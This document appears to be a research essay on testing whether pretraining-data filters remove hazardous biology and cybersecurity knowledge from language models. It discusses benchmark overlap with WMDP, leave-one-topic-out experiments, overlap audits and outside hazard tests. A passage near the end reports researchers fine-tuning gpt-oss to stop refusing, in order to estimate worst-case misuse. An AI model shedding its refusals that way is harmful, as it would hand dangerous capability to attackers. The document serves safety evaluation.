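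To check, they searched the corpus for every word of at least seven letters in each correct answer, excluding very common words. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of biology questions and 46.1% of cybersecurity questions. They then read the first five cybersecurity matches and judged four to be coincidences. "Special", from an answer about passwords, had matched "specially" in a document about attacks on phone memory, and "Downloads" had matched part of a web address. The only real match was a command for a hacking tool, and the corpus includes an explanation of that command with a similar example.

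From this they estimate that the corpus covers roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five matches are too few to justify such a narrow range, and one in five of the 46.1% that matched is 9.2%, which is already below it. With a sample of five, the 95% confidence interval for the share of real matches runs from roughly 1% to 72%, so the corpus could cover anywhere from under 1% to about a third of the questions. Even this wide interval assumes a random sample, but these were the first five matches.

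The 46.1% isn't a firm upper limit either, although the team treat it as one. Their search ignored short words, including most abbreviations, and would miss a document that explained the answer in different words. The score drop also fits their estimate poorly. The original model scores about 44%, or 19 points above chance. If its knowledge were spread evenly across the questions, erasing 10–15% of it would lower the score by 1.9 to 2.9 points, slightly less than the 3 to 5 they observed.

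The contrast with biology is also hard to interpret. The biology corpus has about 150 million tokens and the cybersecurity corpus only about 8 million, so a given word is far more likely to appear in the biology corpus by chance. The team did not inspect any biology matches. The evidence for a close link between corpus and questions is better in biology, because WMDP's creators say that some of the questions came from papers in that corpus.

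The main point holds despite these objections, because most of the matches checked so far were false, and some cybersecurity questions clearly test something that no document in the corpus contains. For example, one requires a model to work out the output of a short program step by step.

A mismatch of this kind could make a good filter look useless. If a developer built a cybersecurity filter from the forget corpus and it removed all the knowledge the corpus represents, but only a tenth of the questions depended on that knowledge, the score would fall from 44% to about 42.1%. Sampling error on 1,987 questions is about 1.1 points, so the developer might attribute the drop to chance and discard the filter. The coverage gap here is negative.

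But a small drop in the score can also be accurate. If the hazard includes the ability to work out what a program does, and models learn that from ordinary code, then a filter that removes only hacking guides leaves that ability in place. Whether low overlap means the filter failed, or that it worked and the score missed it, depends on what the questions are supposed to represent, which can't be determined from the score. Scoring questions about facts separately from questions about skills would at least show which kind had changed.

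### Adding suppression to a filter

Filtering and unlearning are becoming harder to tell apart. *DETER* (2026) tests combining document filtering with active suppression of the target subject during pretraining, and compares this with filtering alone and with RMU after training. It uses biology as a related subject that the models should keep. At every model size, the combination made it substantially harder to teach models the missing knowledge than either of the other methods did, with limited damage to what the models were supposed to retain.

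If that result holds for weapons knowledge, developers who release their models' parameters will have good reason to add suppression to filtering. The model could then learn to fail on a recognisable subject, a risk that filtering alone largely avoids. A low WMDP score could come from filtering, suppression, or both, and the developer would need to test the model with filtering alone to tell how much the filter had contributed.

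## Building a hazard test the filter has not seen

A test's questions, source documents, topics, or writers can be new to a filter. Each kind of novelty can reveal a different error, so a developer who picks the wrong kind may miss the filter's errors.

### Four degrees of separation

| What is new | Error it can reveal | Error that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | Fitting to the benchmark's particular questions, including lucky scores | Fitting to the papers and topics behind them |
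| The source documents | Fitting to the papers that supplied keywords or labels | Fitting to the topics |
| The topics | The coverage gap, at least among topics the developer has thought of | Hazards missing from the developer's list |
| The authors, who also keep the questions private | Blind spots in the developer's list, and repeated tuning against one test | Hazards that the outside authors also missed |

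Claude wrote 1,000 new questions for O'Brien and colleagues, but it wrote them from abstracts in the forget corpus. To base the questions on new source documents, the team would have needed biology papers from outside the corpus.

Li and colleagues suggest writing future questions from papers published after a model's training data ends, so that the model can't have memorised them. This is a good way to test understanding, but it works poorly for testing a filter because the unfiltered model wouldn't know those facts either, and filtering can't lower a score that is already at chance. To test a filter, the papers have to be old enough for the unfiltered model to have learned from them.

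A test written by outsiders may still cover subjects the developer already knows. This would happen if a government laboratory based its secret questions on WMDP's six biology headings. The laboratory should draw up its own list of hazards and show the developer the headings only after the developer has finished the filter.

The private check by Li and colleagues, described earlier, used new, more dangerous questions. Its results support using milder questions in place of more dangerous ones, but only on the same topics. The check included only four comparisons (two models, each before and after unlearning), and with 122 questions, each private score has a sampling error of about four percentage points.

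### Leaving out one topic at a time

A developer can use WMDP's six biology headings to imitate a hazard that the filter's designers overlooked. For a filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built, the procedure would be:

1. Sort the forget papers and the benchmark questions by topic.
2. Choose one topic to withhold. Remove every paper that deals with it from the seed documents, along with any lectures, articles or exams based on those papers.
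3. Rebuild the whole filter from the other five topics, including the keywords, the frequency cut-off, the classifier and its threshold. Drop any keyword that only the withheld papers supplied.
4. Filter the training data and train a new model.
5. Score the model on all six topics, then put the withheld topic back and repeat with the next one.

Comparing the raw fall in score on the withheld topic with the fall on the other five can be misleading, because topics differ in how much an unfiltered model knows about them, which affects how far each score can fall. For example, the strong filter tested by O'Brien and colleagues lowered accuracy by 24 points on WMDP questions that models could guess from the answer options, and by only 8.5 points on the rest. But it removed similar shares of the above-chance score, 50% on the first group and 47% on the second.

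It is safer to compare each topic with itself. After six runs, the developer has six scores on reverse genetics, one from a model whose filter was built without that topic and five from models whose filters included it. The questions are identical, so the developer can calculate:

**carry-over = fall in score when the topic was withheld / average fall when it was included**

Suppose the unfiltered model scores 37% on reverse genetics. The five models whose filters included the topic average 26%, and the sixth, whose filter omitted it, scores 31%. These are drops of 11 and 6 points, so the carry-over is 6 / 11, or about 0.55. The filter keeps just over half of its effect when the topic is omitted.

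This number would help narrow the wide ranges given earlier for the strong filter. If WMDP's topics make up half of the biological hazard, the cloze result is compatible with a true reduction between 50% and 100%. A carry-over of 0.55 to the untested half would put the true reduction at about 77%.

Single topics have too few questions for precise results. If viral vectors make up about 18% of the 1,076 cloze questions, as they do of the current full set of biology questions, there are about 190 questions on them. Sampling error alone could then shift the difference between two models' scores by four or five points, compared with the strong filter's total effect of about 12 points on the cloze score. Pooling the topics reduces this error to about two points. The developer takes each question's result from the model whose filter was built without that question's topic, then combines the results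 into one withheld-topic score over all 1,076 questions.

### Labelling the papers

The first step is hard without a public record of which paper each question came from. Li and colleagues could release this record if they still have it. Otherwise, a developer has to reconstruct the topics.

A language model could read each of the 24,453 papers and mark every heading that applies. At about 6,200 tokens a paper, this would take roughly 150 million tokens, which is little compute compared with training. Biosecurity specialists could then check 100 papers per heading, which would measure each heading's error rate to within about ten percentage points. Many papers will fit several headings. For example, a study of how to reconstruct a virus may also concern viral vectors. The developer should remove every paper marked with the withheld heading, even if it also has others. The same model can label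 the questions, and comparing its counts with the published number of questions under each heading provides a rough check.

The developer should also search the remaining papers for answers to the withheld questions. If papers filed under virology answer most of the questions about viral vectors, the filter's design material still covers that topic.

WMDP's retain corpus, which supplies the harmless examples, was built to exclude all six topics, so a developer who withholds viral vectors still has a "harmless" set with few papers about them. Nobody would have excluded papers about an unforeseen hazard, so the filter could learn to keep them. A stricter test would therefore put some of the withheld papers in with the harmless ones.

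### How far away the withheld topic is

The result also depends on which topic the developer withholds. For example, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. The researchers trained it further on all but one species in a genus of viruses, then measured how well it predicted the remaining species. In both genera they tried, 50 training steps were enough for it to predict that species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data.

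The results were very different when Wei and colleagues withheld a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family. In one family, 1,000 steps reduced the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts) by about 20%, which still left it higher than on harmless DNA. In the other, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. The experiment covers only two families and tests adding knowledge rather than filtering it out, but it shows that withheld data can differ greatly in how close it is to the training data. The protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, which arranged viruses in shells from more to less dangerous, had the advantage of a family tree for deciding which viruses count as near.

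At least four of WMDP's six headings are largely about viruses, so a filter built without one of them will have learned much of its vocabulary from the others. That vocabulary would probably help less with toxins or crop diseases. A seventh run could withhold all four virus-heavy headings and build the filter only from past weapons programmes and expanding access. If that filter still removed most of the model's virology knowledge, its designers would have much better reason to expect it to work on a hazard they had missed.

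### Cost and cheaper versions

O'Brien and colleagues put a full training run at about 15,600 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. Six runs would take about 94,000 GPU-hours and cost $188,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour, close to the cost of producing WMDP. Building and applying a filter adds less than 1% to the compute for each run. The unfiltered and fully filtered models already exist, so nobody would need to retrain them.

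One way to save money is to filter only the final stage of training, which covers 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. The team has released checkpoints, or saved copies of the models, from just before that stage. The unfiltered checkpoint would be a poor starting point, because training on 500 billion unfiltered tokens has already given it much of the knowledge the benchmark tests. It would be better to start from the strongly filtered checkpoint and run the final stage seven times, once with each of the six incomplete filters and once with no filter.

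If the score on viral vectors rises as much with a filter built from the other five topics as with no filter, the five-topic filter is letting material on viral vectors through. The seven runs would need about 10,000 GPU-hours. The final stage suits this experiment because nearly a quarter of its tokens come from academic papers. But the earlier stage would still have used a filter built from all six topics, so the experiment would understate how much a model learns about a topic when the filter's designers leave it out from the start.

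Some useful checks require no training. For example, a developer could rebuild the blocklist without one topic and count how many of the withheld papers it still flags. If it flags 98% of them, as the full list did with the ordinary test papers, the training experiment is less urgent. If it flags only 40%, the developer has found a serious weakness in the filter.

Evaluators can also sort the existing questions by whether a blocklist term appears in the question or its correct answer, then compare the released models' accuracy on the two groups. Suppose filtering lowers accuracy from 43% to 33% on questions with a listed term, but only from 43% to 41% on the others. The filter's effect would then seem to depend heavily on its vocabulary. Equal drops would be harder to interpret, because a question about an old weapons programme may contain no blocklisted laboratory terms even though nearly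 every document that answers it does, so the filter would have removed those documents anyway.

### Auditing the overlap

Before training anything, a developer can measure how much the material used to design the filter overlaps with the outcome benchmark. The audit should cover everything that shaped the filter, including the seed documents, keywords, labelled examples and instructions given to any labelling model. There are three ways to compare this material with the benchmark, and each detects different kinds of overlap.

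Word matching takes the least work of the overlap checks. The auditor counts the questions that share a keyword, or several rare words in a row, with the design material. This finds copied questions and shared names, but it misses paraphrases and produces false matches. The SHRED team read five of their matches and found that four were coincidences. An auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen matches can estimate the share of real ones to within about ten percentage points.

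The next method compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that BETR used to represent the meaning of texts. For each question, the auditor finds the closest passage in the seed documents. The distances mean little alone, because any two texts about viruses are fairly close, so the auditor needs the same measurement for a comparison set, such as ordinary biology exam questions or hazard questions by other authors. If WMDP's questions are much closer to the seed documents than the other hazard questions are, the benchmark is probably an easy test for the filter.

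The most direct method is to check whether a seed document answers the question. The auditor takes the closest passages found by the embedding search and gives them to a model that got the question wrong without them. If the model now answers correctly, and a person confirms that the passage supports the answer, the question and the filter share a source of facts. O'Brien and colleagues already have suitable models, since their filtered models did badly on questions about paper abstracts until they could consult the abstracts. On four-option questions, a model that had failed could guess correctly on a second try a quarter of the time, so the auditor should also test each question with an irrelevant passage for comparison.

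A filter for biological weapons should share topics with any test of knowledge about them, so a high overlap doesn't mean that the filter is bad. The audit lets the developer split the score between questions that the seed documents answer and questions they don't. If filtering lowers accuracy by 12 points on the first group and 11 on the second, the developer has little reason to worry about fitting to particular papers. If accuracy on the second group falls by only 3 points, the overall score is a poor guide to other questions, even on the same topics. This split can't reveal a hazard that both the filter and the benchmark omit, so the auditor also needs a list of hazards drawn up without reference to either.

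### A record of each use

A developer should also keep a record of every time the outcome benchmark influenced the filter. Each entry would give the date, the version of the filter, the questions used, the score and any decision that followed. The record should include uses that produced no score, such as reading the questions to get ideas for keywords or choosing a mixture of training data to make the unfiltered model do well on the benchmark.

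Such a record lets other people estimate the selection effect. O'Brien and colleagues published results for all four combinations of their two filters across the two stages of training. Accuracy ranged from 34.0% to 36.8% on the robust multiple-choice questions and from 24.4% to 26.8% on cloze, and no combination came first on both. If the four were equally good and their sampling errors independent, the best multiple-choice score, 34.0%, would be about 1.7 points too low. That is small compared with the fall of about nine points from the unfiltered model.

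The record has to start before the first filter, because developers rarely remember how many things they tried. Developers can also use it to judge when a test needs protection from overfitting. A developer who expects dozens of rounds could use the reusable holdout described earlier, and one who expects three could save a second test for the end.

### Other hazard tests

Several alternatives to WMDP already exist, and they are independent of it to very different degrees.

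| Test | What it involves | What it shares with WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems that come up in virology laboratories | A focus on viruses, and SecureBio, an organisation involved in both |
| LAB-Bench | Practical biology tasks such as planning DNA cloning and correcting protocols | Some laboratory methods, but no focus on hazards |
| BioRiskEval | Predicting virus sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence | A focus on viruses, and several authors, but no questions |
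| Private question sets | Varies | Usually unknown to outsiders |
| Uplift studies | People write attack plans with and without a model | The general subject, but no questions |

The Virology Capabilities Test is the most natural second test for a language model. It asks about practical know-how that papers often leave out, so a model that has only memorised papers may do badly. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as challenging and note that it combines text and images. Both features are drawbacks in filtering research, because a text-only model with seven billion parameters might score so low without a filter that the test could not show the filter's effect. The test also covers virology, which WMDP already covers well, so it could show that a filter was fitted to WMDP's style of question, but it would provide little evidence about toxins or plant diseases.

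LAB-Bench mostly tests skills that a filter should preserve. If a filtered model can no longer plan an ordinary cloning experiment, the filter has probably deleted too much. Keeping that ability is not evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

Wei and colleagues introduced BioRiskEval to test models that work with genetic sequences, so it can't score a text filter. It has three parts: about 10 million virus sequences from a public archive, 156,178 mutations with laboratory measurements of their effects, and 369 measurements of how lethal influenza strains are in mice. The sequences cover 57 virus families, so it's easy to score the families that a filter's designers considered separately from those they didn't. Several of the researchers also worked on WMDP, but this matters less than it would for a written exam because the answers come from laboratory measurements and a public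 archive. The choice of viruses could still reflect shared ideas about which hazards matter.

Companies also use private tests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on two sets of questions, one written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific about tacit laboratory knowledge and a new one about troubleshooting experiments. They also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit, on four outside tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test and one on human pathogens. Tests like these are harder to fit by accident than a public benchmark, but a company that uses the same private set for every model can still tune its filters to that set over the years.

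WMDP is still in use despite these newer tests. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) uses WMDP's biology and chemistry questions to measure hazardous knowledge, alongside other automated tests and studies with human participants.

### Testing what people can do with a model

Human studies avoid the problem of question selection by testing whether a model helps someone plan an attack, which researchers call uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Amazon covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For most of the study, the researchers recruited people with a little relevant education, such as one college course in biology but no degree in it. One group planned with a model, and another used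 only a search engine and other public tools. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts who did not know which group had written a plan then graded its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

The study found material uplift only for radiological weapons, although the model sometimes gave expert-quality instructions in other areas. So a model can contain expert knowledge without providing material uplift, and a question set measures only the knowledge.

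To test a filter this way, researchers would compare people using a filtered model with people using an unfiltered one. The plans in Gupta and colleagues' study run from acquiring materials to deployment, so they cover the release of an agent, on which WMDP has few questions. But the participants worked from set scenarios, and the choice of agents and targets could leave other gaps. The method is also slow and expensive, and people vary so much that a small study could miss a real difference between two filters, so it is better suited to checking a finished filter than to choosing among ten thresholds.

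### Test material from a nuclear agency

A developer can get help from a body that has knowledge the developer is not allowed to have. For example, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier for conversations with its Claude models. The classifier checks users' conversations with a finished model rather than filtering training data, but building it raised the same problem of separating design from testing.

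NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list, which could be shared outside the agency, of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the company generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA examples, and the agency checked whether the results matched the right labels. The company then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

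In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have had a fair chance of flagging none of them. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

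The NNSA's involvement gave the test better labels than the company could have produced alone. But the test was not independent, because the agency supplied both the list of signs and the example prompts, and the company revised the classifier after seeing the results. A better test came about partly by chance, when Anthropic staff who didn't know about the classifier were testing harmful prompts in their routine work and the classifier caught those prompts. The staff had at least chosen them without reference to the classifier's design.

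The same arrangement could work for a training-data filter, with one change. The agency would give the developer examples from some topics and withhold the others. After the developer finished the filter, the agency would test the filtered and unfiltered models in its own secure facility and report one score for the shared topics and one for the withheld topics. The developer would learn how well the filter carried over to new topics without seeing any of the secret questions.

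### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell how independent a company's tests were, because companies publish so little about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues complained about this in 2025, and reporting has improved only slightly since. In 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* noted that documents accompanying new models often omit how much data the developer filtered out and how much compute the filtering took, which makes precise comparisons hard. Gupta and colleagues cite a review by the STREAM project, which proposes standards for reporting chemical and biological tests. The review found no model report that met all of the project's criteria.

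OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is one of the better-documented cases. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company reused the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, two months after WMDP, so OpenAI may well have designed the filters before the benchmark was public. If so, OpenAI could not have fitted them to WMDP, which would be an advantage of reusing them. But the paper doesn't give the filters' date, their seed documents or the share of text they removed.

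Wallace and colleagues also tested whether halving gpt-oss's biology data had an effect. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests but whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data seems to have made little difference. The comparison can't show whether the CBRN filters worked, because the team had no version of gpt-oss trained without them.

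Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's first open-weight model, lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as part of its safety work. That phrase could mislead a quick reader, because the report describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit or similar material, and leaves filters for individual harms to the future. Beam's results on biological tests are therefore not evidence about hazard filtering.

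Developers of biological models can more easily be precise about what they exclude, because virus databases exist and there is no comparable catalogue of dangerous text. Evo 2's rule excluding viruses that infect eukaryotes fits in one sentence, and anyone with a virus database can work out what it covers. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also excluded a large set of viral proteins.

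Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI and worked on the study by O'Brien and colleagues, told Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that companies avoid describing their training data because of competition and copyright. Security is another reason to withhold details, since a full blocklist might point an attacker to useful terms. But a developer could reveal where its seed documents came from, the broad topics they covered, when it finished the filter, how much text the filter removed and how many filtered models it scored. Readers could then judge how independent a test is without the developer publishing a list of dangerous terms.

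### Objections

Outsiders cannot check a secret test, which is a serious drawback. Because WMDP is public, O'Brien and colleagues could discover that three models got between 50% and 55% of its biology questions right from the answer options alone. The same flaw in a private set might go unnoticed for years. The body that holds the questions can reduce this risk by publishing how many there are on each topic, how well models do when they see only the answer options, and how the unfiltered model scored. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the file in advance, which would expose any later change to the questions. A second organisation with the right clearances could check the questions themselves. Some trust is still necessary, so a private score works best alongside a public one, with any disagreement between the two investigated.

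Every held-out test also becomes less reliable with use. Developers learn from the results even if they never see the questions, and public tests end up in training data. Wallace and colleagues deliberately trained gpt-oss on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and on the cloning tasks from LAB-Bench to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, so neither set could then serve as a fresh test of the resulting model. The practical answer is to keep replacing tests. After an outside body has used a set several times, it can give the developer the set's topics to use in designing the filter, and write new questions on other topics. The filter then gets broader with each round. A new set the size of WMDP costs $200,000, which is modest compared with the cost of training a large commercial model.

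The hardest objection is that some hazards can't be written down as questions. A question may be too dangerous to write down even in private, or the danger may lie in manual skills that experts can't easily describe. In the first case, a secure laboratory could measure how well the filtered and unfiltered models predict secret documents it already holds. This would show whether filtering had made the model worse at the subject, although prediction is only a rough guide to what a model can help someone do. In the second case, a filter has less to remove, because training text can't teach what nobody has written down. A model might still help a beginner acquire the skill by explaining why an experiment failed, and an uplift study using harmless laboratory work could measure that.

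No test can include hazards that nobody has thought of. The closest substitute is to keep some known topics out of the filter's development and test on those. This gives a fair estimate of how the filter handles unknown hazards only if they resemble the known ones about as much as the known ones resemble each other.
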